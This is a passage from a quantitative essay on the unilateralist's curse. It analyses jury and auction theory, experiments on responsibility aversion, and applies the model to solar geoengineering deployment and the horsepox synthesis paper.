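| 2 | 100% | 43.8% | 6.3% | 25.0% |
| 3 | 69.8% | 43.7% | 10.8% | 27.3% |
| 5 | 42.9% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 28.8% |
| 15 | 14.5% | 42.6% | 17.7% | 30.2% |
| Limit for large groups | 0% | 42.3% | 19.2% | 30.8% |

(Two actors should always act on a favourable signal here, so the advice to randomise applies only from three actors upwards.)

Randomising cuts the fifteen actors' error rate from 49.3% to 30.2%, but one actor with the same signal errs only 25% of the time. The group would do better to appoint one member and have the others hold back, which is Armstrong's point about roles. A majority vote among the fifteen would be wrong only 1.7% of the time. The blog post's title describes rational unilateralists as not so cursed, and they do avoid almost certain mistaken action, but the post also calls them "still rather lousy" and recommends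 collaboration.

Actors become more cautious when taking a bad action is worse than missing a good one. If it is 7/3 times as bad, the chance that a very large group takes a bad action falls to 11.8%, but the chance that it misses a good one rises to 68.6%. If it is more than three times as bad, nobody should ever act, because an action still has a 25% chance of being bad after one favourable signal.

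The equilibrium is also fragile. Armstrong shows that when the best common strategy involves randomising, a single actor can change its probabilities without affecting the expected result. If one of the fifteen acted on every favourable signal, the group would still err 30.2% of the time. Each actor therefore has no reason to prefer either choice, but if all fifteen acted on every favourable signal, the error rate would return to 49.3%.

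The analysis comes from the theory of juries. If a conviction requires a unanimous vote, any juror can acquit alone, so acquitting corresponds to acting, and convicting an innocent defendant to missing a good action. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) showed that when jurors reason strategically, larger juries may be more likely to convict an innocent defendant. In the table, the share of good actions missed likewise rises from 6.3% with two actors to 19.2% in the limit.

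### When large groups can do better

Rational actors with yes/no signals do worse as the group grows beyond two, while those with numerical estimates do better. To compare the two on equal terms, suppose good actions are worth +0.67 and bad ones −0.67, with σ = 1, so that the sign of each estimate is right 75% of the time. The best threshold for fifteen actors is then 1.68. They take 13.0% of bad actions and miss 7.7% of good ones, for an overall error rate of 10.4%, about a third of the rate with yes/no signals. With a hundred actors, the error rate is 5.2%.

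A higher bar does better than randomising because it selects the people with the strongest evidence. A favourable signal is three times as likely for a good action as for a bad one, whoever receives it, so randomising chooses by lottery among people with equally strong evidence. With a threshold, people act only on high estimates, which are stronger evidence. An estimate of 1.68 is almost ten times as likely for a good action as for a bad one, and an estimate of 3 is 57 times as likely. As the group grows, it can keep raising the bar and rely on stronger evidence, because someone will still clear the bar if the action is good.

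Finely graded evidence does not always have this effect. In *A Bayesian Model of Voting in Juries*, Duggan and Martinelli (1998) gave jurors a continuous range of signals and found a single best cutoff, much like the threshold T. In the abstract of this draft, they state without qualification that under unanimity the chance of a mistake stays above zero however large the jury. But their theorem requires a limit on a certain measure of the strength of the evidence. They state this condition in the abstract of the later version (1999) and add that without it the chance of a mistake may go to zero.

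One of Duggan and Martinelli's examples shows why graded signals are not enough. Each juror sees a number drawn from an exponential distribution whose average is higher for guilty defendants. Suppose that average is twice as high as for innocent defendants, guilt and innocence are equally likely, and both mistakes are equally bad. By their formulas, a unanimous jury then convicts 25% of innocent defendants and acquits 50% of guilty ones, regardless of its size.

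In this example, evidence of guilt can be arbitrarily strong, but evidence of innocence is limited, because even a signal close to zero is only twice as likely for an innocent defendant as for a guilty one. Since one juror alone can bring about an acquittal, a large jury would need strong evidence of innocence. Similarly, a large group of actors needs the possibility of very strong evidence *for* the action, and very strong evidence against it would not be a substitute.

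Martinelli (2002), in *Convergence results for unanimous voting*, derived a necessary condition for such a jury to approach the decision it would make with perfect information. The condition is equivalent to one Paul Milgrom found for auctions in 1979. Martinelli also gives an example in which convergence is reasonably fast. With normally distributed errors it is rather slow, since going from fifteen actors to a hundred only halves the error rate.

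With normal errors, a high enough estimate can be arbitrarily strong evidence that an action is good, but this may not hold with heavy-tailed errors. Suppose an action is worth either +1 or −1, and errors follow a Cauchy distribution centred on zero, with half of them within 0.67 of zero. The strongest evidence that the action is good is then an estimate of about 1.2, which is 10.7 times as likely if the action is good as if it is bad. An estimate of 10 is only 1.5 times as likely, because it implies a large error either way. Raising the bar above 1.2 would therefore select actors with weaker evidence. Actors should be suspicious of extremely favourable estimates, and no simple threshold accounts for this.

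### Shared errors and an unknown number of actors

The best thresholds so far assume that errors are independent and that every actor knows how many others there are. Bostrom and colleagues think both assumptions are unlikely to hold in real cases, but adjusting the thresholds is manageable in simple versions of the model.

The best threshold is lower when the actors share some of their errors. If half of the error variance is common to all the actors (ρ = 0.5), the best threshold for five actors under the symmetric prior is about 0.81 instead of 1.13. A higher threshold corrects for the risk of being the most optimistic member of the group, and only private errors can make one actor more optimistic than another. As ρ approaches 1, the actors' estimates become identical and the best threshold falls to zero.

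At ρ = 0.5, the best threshold raises the five actors' payoff from 0.251 to 0.304, not far below the 0.315 they would get by averaging their estimates. If they overlook the correlation and use a threshold of 1.13, they still get 0.295, so this mistake lowers their payoff much less than ignoring the curse does.

The number of actors may be harder to establish. A state considering aerosols has some idea which other states could release them, but a scientist with a dangerous result may not know how many laboratories have found the same thing. The table shows the payoff when actors with independent errors use the best threshold for the number they assume:

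| Actual number | Assume 1 (T = 0) | Assume 5 (T = 1.13) | Assume 20 (T = 1.84) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.282 | 0.205 | 0.121 |
| 5 | 0.211 | 0.332 | 0.280 |
| 20 | 0.090 | 0.289 | 0.354 |

Mistaking a group of five for one of twenty, or the reverse, reduces the payoff by about a sixth. Assuming that one is alone when there are twenty actors reduces it by three-quarters. Assuming that there are twenty when one is alone reduces it by more than half, because nobody else will take the good actions that the lone actor passes up. If all three group sizes were equally likely, the average payoff would be 0.276 with the middle threshold, 0.252 with the high one and 0.194 with the naive one.

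This tolerance partly answers a practical objection. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually calculate the exact threshold, since they only approximate ideal reasoners and the value of a real action seldom comes as a single number. The exact threshold is out of reach in most cases, but under this prior five actors do better than naive ones with any threshold from just above zero to more than 1.84, so a rough adjustment captures much of the benefit. The prior is a more serious obstacle, because people who disagree about an action may well disagree about the value of the average action too. If that average is −1 instead of zero, the best threshold for five actors rises from 1.13 to 1.62.

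## Do people behave as the model assumes?

The basic formula for P assumes that actors ignore one another. The version with a higher threshold assumes that they take the others into account and raise their thresholds by the right amount. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) tested what people do in eight experiments with 1,518 participants and three supplemental studies with another 847. Elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges responded to scenarios, and members of the public played games for money. In each case, everyone able to bring about an event had the same goal but different information about whether the event would serve it, as in the model of Bostrom and colleagues.

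Lewis and colleagues found two tendencies that work against each other. People often go ahead when their own information only slightly favors an action, even though others might know more, so they act too often. But they also avoid sole responsibility for unexpectedly bad outcomes, so they sometimes decline an action that looks good to them. The first tendency is usually stronger, and the curse appears. Lewis's curriculum vitae of March 2025 still listed the study as a working paper (Lewis 2025).

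### The two-box game

In one of the games, a prize is equally likely to be in box A or box B. The group opens A unless at least one member chooses B, in which case the whole group opens B. Opening B is therefore the unilateral action, which is good if the prize is in B and bad if it is in A.

Each player first commits to a threshold from 51 to 100, then receives a private signal that points to one of the boxes. The signal's strength is the percentage chance that it is right, and is equally likely to be any whole number from 51 to 100. A player chooses B if the signal points to B and is at least as strong as the player's threshold.

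Suppose three players have set thresholds of 60, 75 and 90. The first receives a signal of 65 for B, and the second and third receive signals of 80 and 85 for A. Together, the signals favour A by about twelve to one, but the group opens B because the first player's signal exceeds 60.

These rules come from Baldava (2025), who reproduced the fifth experiment as a computer simulation, *Unilateralist*, for a Santa Fe Institute course. The simulation has no human participants, so it can't confirm how people behave. But its code contains approximate figures for the thresholds that the experiment's participants set, and a formula for the equilibrium threshold, at which no player could gain by changing only their own threshold.

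The rules are simple enough to check the equilibrium independently. Write the common threshold t as a fraction and treat signal strength as continuous between 0.5 and 1. If the prize is in B, a player chooses B with probability 1 − t² and holds back with probability t². If the prize is in A, a player wrongly chooses B with probability (1 − t)² and holds back with probability t(2 − t). A player's choice of B matters only if the other N − 1 players have all held back. At the equilibrium threshold, the two boxes must then be equally likely:

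t/(1 − t) × (t/(2 − t))^(N−1) = 1.

For two players the solution is exactly 2/3, or about 67 on the game's scale. Baldava's formula, 100 − 55.96/N^0.73, is within about one point of the exact solution for the group sizes below.

### How far people raise the bar

In Baldava's code, the average threshold is 75.8 for a group of three playing for one cent. Each additional member raises it by 0.025, and a prize of one dollar adds 4.4. The table compares these thresholds with the exact equilibrium:

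| Group size | People, one-cent prize | People, one-dollar prize | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76 | 80 | 67 |
| 3 | 76 | 80 | 74 |
| 5 | 76 | 80 | 82 |
| 10 | 76 | 80 | 89 |
| 30 | 76 | 81 | 95 |
| 100 | 78 | 83 | 98 |

People are more cautious than the model's naive players, who choose B whenever the signal points to it, however weakly. The average participant chooses B only when it is at least about three times as likely as A. But this caution barely increases with the number of other players. When the group grows from three players to a hundred, the equilibrium threshold rises by 24 points and people's threshold by only 2.4.

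The figures for people are only as accurate as Baldava's approximation, which assumes that thresholds rise linearly with group size. But the thresholds barely rise, which fits what Lewis and colleagues say about neglecting what others might know.

The next table gives the chance that the group opens B when the prize is in A, assuming every player uses the same threshold. The third column uses people's average threshold for the one-cent prize.

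| Group size | Naive players | People's average threshold | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 43.8% | 11.4% | 21.0% |
| 3 | 57.8% | 16.6% | 18.7% |
| 5 | 76.3% | 26.0% | 15.8% |
| 10 | 94.4% | 44.8% | 12.2% |
| 30 | 99.98% | 81.9% | 7.4% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 99.2% | 3.8% |

A threshold near 76 roughly halves the naive error rate for ten players but barely lowers it for a hundred. In the model's terms, people use a fixed threshold above zero, which delays the growth of P but doesn't stop it.

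According to Baldava, one of the main remedies that Lewis and colleagues suggest is to limit how many people can impose the event. This makes sense if people won't adjust to the size of their group, because someone can then choose a size that suits how they behave. If everyone's threshold is about 76, groups of four or five open the wrong box least often, in 16% of all rounds. Groups of ten do so in 23% of rounds, and groups of thirty in 41%. Groups of fewer than four also do worse, because they often leave the prize in B. A lone player is wrong in 32% of rounds.

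### Differences between people

The average threshold understates the risk, because one incautious player is enough to open B. Baldava's code spreads the thresholds around their average with a standard deviation of 13.5 points, within the limits of 51 and 100. By that approximation, about a fifth of people would choose B on a signal of 65, which means B is less than twice as likely as A. A group of ten has about a 90% chance of including at least one such person.

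This variation in thresholds may explain why Lewis and colleagues find that people often act on a slight advantage, even though the average participant requires odds of three to one. With ten players, it raises the chance of wrongly opening B from 44.8% to 53.6%. Persuading the average participant to be more careful would therefore help less than persuading the least careful ones. In the earlier model, actors differ only in their errors, but differences in their willingness to act have a similar effect.

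The participants' low thresholds were reasonable only if they believed that everyone else was much more careful than they were. If nobody else would ever choose B, a player's own signal would be the only relevant evidence, and the best threshold would be about 50. In a group of ten, a threshold of 76 is correct for someone who expects the other nine to require about 94. But if the others behave as they do in Baldava's approximation, the correct threshold is about 98, well above the equilibrium of 89.

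### Reluctance to be responsible

The effect of the prize is harder to explain as a calculation. Everyone wants the group to open the right box, however much the prize is worth, so the equilibrium threshold is the same for a cent as for a dollar. Ordinary risk aversion doesn't explain the effect either, because the only possible results are winning the prize and not winning it, and people would maximise the chance of winning whatever their attitude to risk.

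Reluctance to be responsible does explain it. If B turns out to be empty, the player who chose it has caused the loss, whereas no single player is responsible for a loss from leaving A as the default. The reluctance is presumably stronger when a dollar is at stake. Players might instead think harder about a larger prize and come closer to seeing the curse. Both explanations predict a higher threshold in a group of thirty. But in a group of two or three, people's threshold for one cent is already above the equilibrium, so harder thinking should lower it. Baldava's code raises the threshold by 4.4 points in these groups too, although it applies the same increase to every group size and so may not reflect what small groups did.

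Lewis and colleagues report that responsibility aversion reduces excessive action when only a few people can impose the event and they know that the stakes are high. Group size matters because the equilibrium threshold is not very high with few players, so a general reluctance to act can be enough to reach it. In the approximation, people's average threshold is at or above the equilibrium for groups of up to three when the prize is one cent and up to four when it is one dollar. For a group of twenty, the number of states in the aerosol example, the equilibrium is 93, far above people's threshold at either prize.

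The two tendencies need not cancel exactly, even in small groups. Two players with a one-dollar prize would wrongly open B only 7.7% of the time, compared with 21.0% in equilibrium, but they would miss a prize in B 41% of the time instead of 20%. Their reluctance removes the curse but makes them wrong more often overall, 24.5% of the time instead of 20.4%. The two errors are equally bad in the game, but if wrongly opening B could kill people, the extra caution might be worthwhile.

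There is independent evidence that people avoid bearing guilt alone. In *Moral transgressions by groups*, Feess, Kerzenmacher and Muehlheusser (2021) had groups of three vote on a moral transgression and varied how many votes it needed to pass. People voted for it more often when it needed more votes. The effect persisted when Feess and colleagues counted only pivotal votes, which decide the outcome, so it cannot be fully explained by members voting against the transgression while relying on others to pass it. They concluded that members were sharing the guilt. Further treatments separated two motives, shared responsibility and a wish to agree with the group.

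The participants in that experiment were voting on something they could recognise as wrong, while an actor in the unilateralist's curse believes the action is good. The study is therefore evidence that the motive exists, but it doesn't measure how strongly the motive would affect a well-meaning actor.

Rules that require several actors to agree could lower the threshold each sets for acting, because sharing the guilt makes each actor less responsible. In the earlier model with five actors, V* = −1 and σ = 1, the chance of a mistaken action is 29.2% if any one of them can act and each has a threshold of 0.5. If two must agree and guilt sharing lowers everyone's threshold to zero, the chance is still only 18.1%. The two rules become equally risky only if the threshold falls to about −0.2, at which actors support some actions they expect to do harm. Requiring a second actor thus seems worthwhile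 unless sharing the guilt makes people much less careful.

### Juries and auctions

Economists tested the same kind of reasoning long before the curse was named. When a conviction must be unanimous, a juror's vote matters only if all the others vote to convict, so rational jurors should sometimes vote to convict even when their own evidence points to innocence. If each juror's evidence is right 75% of the time, and convicting an innocent person is as bad as acquitting a guilty one, jurors whose evidence points to innocence should still vote to convict 30% of the time in a jury of three and 57% in a jury of five.

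*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* reports that in a jury experiment by Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), individuals did follow this unobvious logic of unanimity, but the theory was less successful at predicting the verdicts of whole groups. A modest departure from the theory by each juror can change a group's verdicts substantially, because the probability of a unanimous vote is the product of the jurors' individual probabilities. For example, if jurors in a group of five vote against their own evidence of innocence 45% of the time instead of the 57% the theory predicts, the jury convicts 7.0% of innocent defendants instead of 14.4%, and acquits 52% of guilty ones instead of 43%.

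The jury result makes people look more rational than the two-box game does, but both results could be right. Jurors may understand that unanimity changes what their vote means but still adjust too little for the number of other jurors, which is what makes large groups dangerous.

Experiments on the winner's curse test whether people draw the right conclusion from what others do. In the acquiring-a-company game, which Samuelson and Bazerman devised in 1985, a buyer bids for a company whose value only the seller knows. The company is worth v to the seller and 1.5v to the buyer. The seller accepts any bid of at least v, so the buyer can infer from an acceptance that v is no higher than the bid.

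Holt and Sherman (1994) ran a version in which v was equally likely to be anywhere between X and X + R. A buyer who allows for the meaning of acceptance should bid 2X in their designs. A buyer who ignores it values the company at its overall average, 1.5(X + R/2), and bids 1.25X + 0.375R. *Cursed Rationalizability* gives the resulting predictions for three designs:

| Design | X | R | Rational bid | Bid ignoring what acceptance means |
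|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner's curse | 1.50 | 4.50 | 3.00 | 3.56 |
| Loser's curse | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| No curse | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The loser's-curse design separates this mistake from overoptimism. Optimistic buyers would bid too much in every design, but buyers who ignore what acceptance means should bid too little in this one. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) reports that people did bid too little in this design and too much in the winner's-curse design. In both, their bids were further from the rational bid than the theory of the mistake predicts. The seller was simulated, so misjudging another person's motives can't explain the result.

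This supports the assumption that actors overlook what others' decisions imply. However, in either design with a curse, the predicted mistaken bid lowers the buyer's average profit only from 0.125 to 0.107, so a buyer would need many rounds to notice the difference.

The game has one buyer, so it cannot be used to test whether the mistake gets worse with more competitors. In Bazerman and Samuelson's coin and paper-clip auctions, the average winning bid rose with the number of bidders. The students also paid more than the objects were worth on average, which rational bidders would not do. The rise alone would not prove that they were irrational, because competition also forces rational bidders to give up some of their profit. The students may have lowered their bids somewhat to allow for the number of rivals, but evidently not by enough.

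Businesses seem to avoid the winner's curse better than inexperienced students do. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* cites a 2003 study of federal auctions by Hendricks and colleagues, which found that firms behaved impressively rationally. A firm that bids repeatedly learns what its purchases were worth, and one that keeps overpaying eventually runs out of money. A state deciding whether to cool the planet is more like an inexperienced student than like these firms, because it has no earlier attempts to learn from and other states share the loss if it is wrong.

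### From players to governments

The two-box game removes the main practical difficulties of a real decision, because players know how many others can act and exactly how reliable their own signal is, while a government has to guess both. People who fail to adjust to a number they know are unlikely to adjust correctly to one they must estimate, so the game may well understate the problem on this point.

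In other respects the experiment may overstate the curse. Governments and research laboratories can often consult one another before acting, while players decide in private. Officials may also have weeks to consider a decision and advisers to warn them about the curse. The players faced real losses, but they were ordinary members of the public. The scenario studies partly address this limitation because they included policymakers and AI researchers. However, responsibility aversion is a reaction to consequences, and a scenario has none for the person answering it. None of the experiments tested experts who faced real losses.

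The biggest gap in the evidence is the effect of stakes, because it covers only two prizes, both tiny, and so can't show how people behave when much more is at stake. In Baldava's approximation, making the prize a hundred times larger raises the threshold by 4.4 points. If every further hundredfold increase did the same, a group of thirty would reach its equilibrium threshold at a prize of about $2.5 million, and responsibility aversion would largely solve the problem for decisions as serious as releasing aerosols. But if the effect levelled off at a few dollars, responsibility aversion would barely reduce the problem.

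In organisations such as states and laboratories, several people usually approve a decision. Internal review can catch an individual's error, as it does in Sah and Stiglitz's teams. But Feess and colleagues' experiment suggests that each person who approves a decision may feel less responsible than a lone decision-maker would. An organisation could therefore have better estimates than an individual and still set a lower threshold for acting on them.

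## Can the model be applied to a real case?

Solar geoengineering is a good test because researchers have studied both who could release the aerosols and what would happen if someone did. Calculating P requires the number of actors, the harm relative to the noise, the correlation between the actors' errors, and the threshold for acting. The published evidence is much better on the number of actors than on the other three.

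### Counting the actors

Horton, Smith and Keith (2025), in *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?*, ask who could cool the planet by 1 °C by 2050, a pace they consider too fast to be sensible. This would take a hundred or more specialised high-altitude aircraft, which do not exist today. Horton and colleagues put the direct cost in the tens of billions of dollars a year, and the United Nations (2025) cites a figure as low as $20 billion for one degree. Many governments could afford that, but Horton and colleagues count only ten countries with an aerospace industry able to build the aircraft: the US, France, Germany, the UK, Japan, Canada, Russia, China, India and Brazil.

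In reply to an email announcing the article, *New Paper on US, China, and Big Geoengineering* (Horton, 2025), Douglas MacMartin, who models aerosol injection, asked why the list includes states that make no aircraft engines. The answer makes a large difference to P. The table applies stricter and stricter criteria to the information in the article, and gives P for independent errors with V* = −1 and σ = 1:

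| Criterion | Actors (N) | P |
|---|---|---|
| Has a leading maker of airframes or engines | 10 | 82.2% |
| Has a leading engine maker | 7 | 70.2% |
| Has leading makers of both | 5 | 57.8% |
| Also has access to airbases at low latitudes in both hemispheres | 4 | 49.9% |
| Could go ahead against strong opposition | 2 | 29.2% |

The last two are the US and China. Horton and colleagues argue that either could withstand pressure from everyone else, and that together they could stop any other state. India, for example, depends on China for the ingredients of the drugs it exports.

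Horton and colleagues' historical evidence for this is mixed. They cite the end of atmospheric nuclear tests as a case where joint superpower opposition succeeded. The US and the Soviet Union agreed to stop such tests in 1963, but France announced its switch to underground tests only in 1974, and China switched in 1980. Two weaker states therefore defied both superpowers for more than a decade, and a state that did the same with geoengineering could do a good deal of it in that time.

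N also depends on which version of the action is considered. In MIT Technology Review's *Solar geoengineering could start soon if it starts small* (2024), Keith and Smith, who support a moratorium, estimate that a country could begin a much smaller deployment in as little as five years. It would cool the planet about as much as sulphur pollution from shipping did before the recent switch to cleaner fuels. In *Low-Altitude High-Latitude Stratospheric Aerosol Injection Is Feasible With Existing Aircraft*, Duffey, Henry and colleagues (2025) point out that existing large jets could release aerosols nearer the poles, where the stratosphere begins at a lower altitude. This could increase the number of actors able to deploy.

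Those additional actors would need about twice as much sulphur to produce the same cooling. In the simulations in *The global climate response to High-Latitude Low-Altitude Stratospheric Aerosol Injection (HiLLA-SAI)* (Duffey, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a tonne of sulphur dioxide released at 13 km produces only 40–53% as much global cooling as one released at 21 km in the tropics. In the model V* is the same whichever actor goes ahead, but here it would probably be lower for the actors with the least capable aircraft.

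Private actors add little to N for now. The start-up Make Sunsets says it has released 213 balloons of sulphur dioxide, but according to LatestLY's *Why Scientists Warn of Privately Funded Geoengineering*, the quantities are too small to affect the climate measurably. Horton and colleagues doubt that a billionaire could do much more, because the companies able to build the aircraft depend on their home governments. Armstrong's cities would face the same obstacle, even if they could afford the project.

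### Noise and shared climate models

Suppose releasing the aerosols would bring benefits worth 3 and do harm worth 4, so that V* = −1. If states estimate each with an independent error whose standard deviation is 20% of the true value, the two standard deviations are 0.6 and 0.8. Then σ = √(0.6² + 0.8²) = 1, and a naive state has a 15.9% chance of going ahead. With errors of 10%, σ is 0.5 and the chance is 2.3%. V* is a small difference between two large quantities, so fairly accurate estimates of each can still give V* the wrong sign.

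Climate models agree quite well on the amount of global cooling. Duffey and Lee's group simulated the same injection at 13 km in three models, which gave 0.58, 0.70 and 0.64 °C. The models agreed less on where the cooling would occur. The Arctic cooled 3.8 times as much as the globe in one model and 2.4 times as much in another. *Should we block some sunlight to cool the planet?* (Roberts, 2026) mentions a factor-of-two disagreement on basic aerosol physics. A state that underestimated the harm in the example by that factor would put it at 2 instead of 4, and the action's value at +1.

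V* also depends on rainfall, ozone, harvests and how other governments react, none of which a figure for global cooling measures. Errors of 10% and 20% are therefore only illustrations, and 20% may well be too small.

The correlation ρ is even harder to determine. The three cooling figures have a standard deviation of 9% of their average, but an error common to all three models would not affect this spread. In the shared-error model, the spread between actors corresponds to σ√(1 − ρ). If the three models' total error in predicting the cooling is typically 20%, a spread of 9% implies that ρ is 0.78. If it is typically 10%, ρ is only 0.12. Agreement between the models is therefore compatible with almost any correlation. Two of the three use versions of the same aerosol module, which is some reason to expect a high correlation, but governments would add their own judgments about politics and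 regional effects, which would lower it.

### The bar that states already face

International law poses few obstacles to releasing aerosols in the stratosphere. According to the Centre for Future Generations, existing treaties do not cover deliberate, non-hostile releases, and the general duty to prevent harm across borders is difficult to enforce.

The political bar is higher. SRM360's *Unilateral Deployment* lists what a lone deployer might face, including sanctions, diplomatic isolation and perhaps military strikes. These costs would be immediate and would fall on the state that acted, while the benefits would take years to appear and everyone would share them. Yahav, Spector and colleagues (2026), in *From Particles to Policy*, add that a lone programme is unlikely to survive politically for the decades it would need to run. (Three of the four authors work for Stardust, a company developing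 particles for this purpose, so they have a commercial interest in the kind of coordination they describe.)

A state that takes these penalties into account needs a higher estimate before it acts, as if its threshold were above zero. But there is no obvious way to convert sanctions into units of V*. The penalties would also deter a beneficial release, unless other states could tell that it was beneficial and refrained from punishing it.

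### A low and a high scenario

The low scenario has two actors with 10% errors (σ = 0.5), a correlation of 0.75 and a threshold of 0.5. The high scenario has twenty actors with 20% errors (σ = 1), a correlation of 0.25 and a threshold of zero. The true value is −1 in both. P is 0.24% in the low scenario and 82.0% in the high one.

The next table shows what happens to each scenario if one input takes its value from the other:

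| Input changed | Low scenario (0.24%) | High scenario (82.0%) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | 1.1% | 27.6% |
| Noise | 10.2% | 27.9% |
| Error correlation | 0.27% | 47.0% |
| Threshold | 3.7% | 56.0% |

In the low scenario, doubling the noise raises P more than fortyfold, while having ten times as many actors raises it less than fivefold. In the high scenario, halving the noise helps about as much as removing eighteen of the twenty actors. These figures suggest that knowing how wrong a government's assessment could be is at least as important as knowing who is able to act, which has been the focus of the literature on lone deployment.

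A range from 0.24% to 82% is too wide to serve as a forecast. The figures also apply only if the aerosols do net harm, which nobody has established. If the aerosols were worth +1, the two cautious actors in the low scenario would release them 91% of the time.

The model treats the decision as final, but a state can stop releasing aerosols. According to Yahav and colleagues, the aerosols' cooling effect would disappear within one to three years. This makes a mistake fairly easy to correct early on. Stopping after decades of further greenhouse gas emissions would be dangerous, because the warming that the aerosols had masked would return quickly.

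### Mistake or conflict of interest?

A harmful release could also happen without any error. In *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, Weitzman (2015) considers a country that feels threatened by climate change and can cool the planet cheaply, harming others. He calls this the "free-driver" problem. Cutting emissions, by contrast, is a free-rider problem, because each country prefers to let others pay. SRM360 explains that the country that wants the coolest planet can push the temperature below what most others would prefer.

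Suppose that ten states have the same, perfectly accurate forecast but want different amounts of cooling, normally distributed with a mean of 0.5 °C and a standard deviation of 0.3 °C. On average, the state that wants the most cooling will want 0.96 °C, and it can impose that on the rest. The calculation is the same as for the highest of ten errors, so adding actors makes both problems worse. But here the states make no forecasting errors (σ = 0), so better science would not change the outcome.

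Weitzman also uses the word "errors", but he means outcomes that a country does not want. A country suffers a type-I error if someone deploys geoengineering that harms it, and a type-II error if nobody deploys geoengineering that would benefit it. He gives the first a relative weight λ and the second 1 − λ. If all countries count equally and a share f of them would benefit, the weighted loss is λ(1 − f) from deployment and (1 − λ)f from holding back. Deployment is then better only if f is greater than λ. If an unwanted deployment is three times as bad as a missed one, λ is 0.75, and deployment should require the support of more than three-quarters of the countries. Weitzman proposes a supermajority rule of this kind. It addresses conflicting interests directly, whereas pooling evidence would help only if countries disagreed about the facts.

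Several observations would help to tell a mistake from a conflict of interest:

- **Response to evidence.** Sharing data should bring states closer together if they disagree because of errors. If their interests differ, better regional forecasts could even drive them further apart.
- **Who is in favour.** Under a conflict of interest, support should follow exposure to heat, drought or flooding. If errors are responsible, states with similar exposure should disagree, depending on which forecasts they trust.
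- **Behaviour afterwards.** A well-meaning state that made a mistake should stop once the damage to others is clear. A free driver has what it wanted and should continue.

Chip.pl's *Chcieli przetestować sposób na ochłodzenie Ziemi. W symulacjach doprowadziło to do wojny* (2026) describes a role-play at Queen Mary University of London that offers some evidence on the first point. Scientists, military officers and former officials played governments and other parties negotiating over geoengineering. They put national interests first, often ignored expert data on the likely effects, hardly changed their positions after news of climate disasters, and never reached an agreement. This looks much more like a conflict of interest than the unilateralist's curse. The players did leave convinced that their rivals had secret programmes, and some of these suspicions were baseless, but these errors were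 about each other, not about V*. A role-play is weak evidence of what governments would do.

Conflicts of interest are likely to grow as the planet warms. *The Geoengineering Put (2026)* argues that a state with severe heat damage may have both the means and the incentive to act alone, and that this threat may lead other countries to coordinate a deployment first. Conflicts of interest and errors of judgment would probably occur together, because a government that stands to gain from cooling has a reason to believe forecasts that understate the harm to others.

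### The horsepox paper

In January 2018, Noyce, Lederman and Evans described in the journal *PLOS ONE* how they had made infectious horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. They presented the work as a step towards a better vaccine. Critics feared that the methods would help someone recreate smallpox, a closely related virus that vaccination had eradicated.

Here N is the number of teams able to do the work and publish it, which is much harder to count than the number of states with an aerospace industry. A team doesn't need a fleet of aircraft and would hardly expect sanctions. If a hundred teams could publish such a result and each had a 1% chance of wrongly judging it safe, the probability P that at least one would publish it would be 63%, assuming their errors were independent. Publication is also irreversible immediately, while a state could halt an aerosol programme early with little lasting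 damage.

Journals can act as a check, but only if they act together. Suppose each journal has an 80% chance of rejecting a dangerous paper on security grounds, and judges independently. A team that submits to five journals in turn still has a 67% chance of getting the paper published, because one acceptance is enough. This puts the journals in a unilateralist situation of their own. Bostrom and colleagues mention a partial remedy from the early 2000s, when a group of journals agreed to screen papers for information that could be misused and to seek outside advice. They note that national laws have the same weakness as separate journals, since the most permissive country can allow what the others forbid.

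It is uncertain whether publishing the horsepox paper was a mistake in the model's sense. People still disagree about whether V* is positive or negative. A conflict of interest is possible here too, because scientists gain professionally from publishing.

### Objections to using the model

One objection is that N depends on whom one counts, as the table of capable states shows. This is less serious for calculating P, because actors who are very unlikely to go ahead barely affect the result. Adding a hundred cities, each with a one in ten thousand chance of releasing aerosols, raises P by at most one percentage point. The calculation goes wrong if one gives every actor on a long list the same chance.

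The choice of group causes more trouble for a vote. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Most officials with access to the documents would presumably have voted against the leak, so deferring to them would have kept the papers secret. Bostrom and colleagues reply that a wider electorate might have approved. But unless a rule sets the electorate in advance, people can pick whichever one gives the answer they want. In the aerosol case, a vote among the ten capable states would exclude Bangladesh, one of Weitzman's examples of a country that might feel threatened enough to want aerosols used.

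Ellsberg's case also supports a broader objection, that lone dissenters have often done good. Bostrom and colleagues concede that unilateral action may have benefited humanity overall, but they offer two replies. First, people may remember the successes better than the failures, perhaps because the successes were rarer but more extreme. Second, if deference to authority already held people back too much, the curse may have moved society closer to the right amount of unilateral action. In the model's terms, custom would have set the threshold too high, and advice to be more cautious would have made matters worse. Bostrom and colleagues suspect that this bias toward deference has weakened in science since the Enlightenment, because scientists now win prizes for originality.

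The second reply seems stronger because it holds even if the record is as good as the objectors claim. It also makes the advice depend on how cautious people in a particular field already are, which someone would have to measure.

Individual cases don't settle the matter either. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium could produce a chain reaction and at first vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he confided in colleagues because he feared a German bomb, and so helped start the British programme. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. His case fits the model well, but Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether his action was harmful on balance. Thomas Austin's release of rabbits in Australia in 1859 was much more clearly harmful, but he wanted them partly for hunting, so he was not purely altruistic, as the model's actors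 are.

Armstrong accepts the mathematics but objects that a society doesn't need every individual to judge well. Courts, markets, politics and academia often get good results by setting biased people against one another. Institutions also adapt to past problems, so they may already limit the curse without anyone having heard of it. He expected international negotiations to limit it for geoengineering, because negotiating states would have to share their information and estimates.

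His argument holds only if the errors are detected before they do much harm. A small aerosol deployment would reveal only some of them. Keith and Smith expect it to reduce important uncertainties, but they also say that its effects on national and regional climates would be very hard to detect against normal variability. A state could therefore learn how the particles behave without learning whether a larger programme would harm its neighbours.

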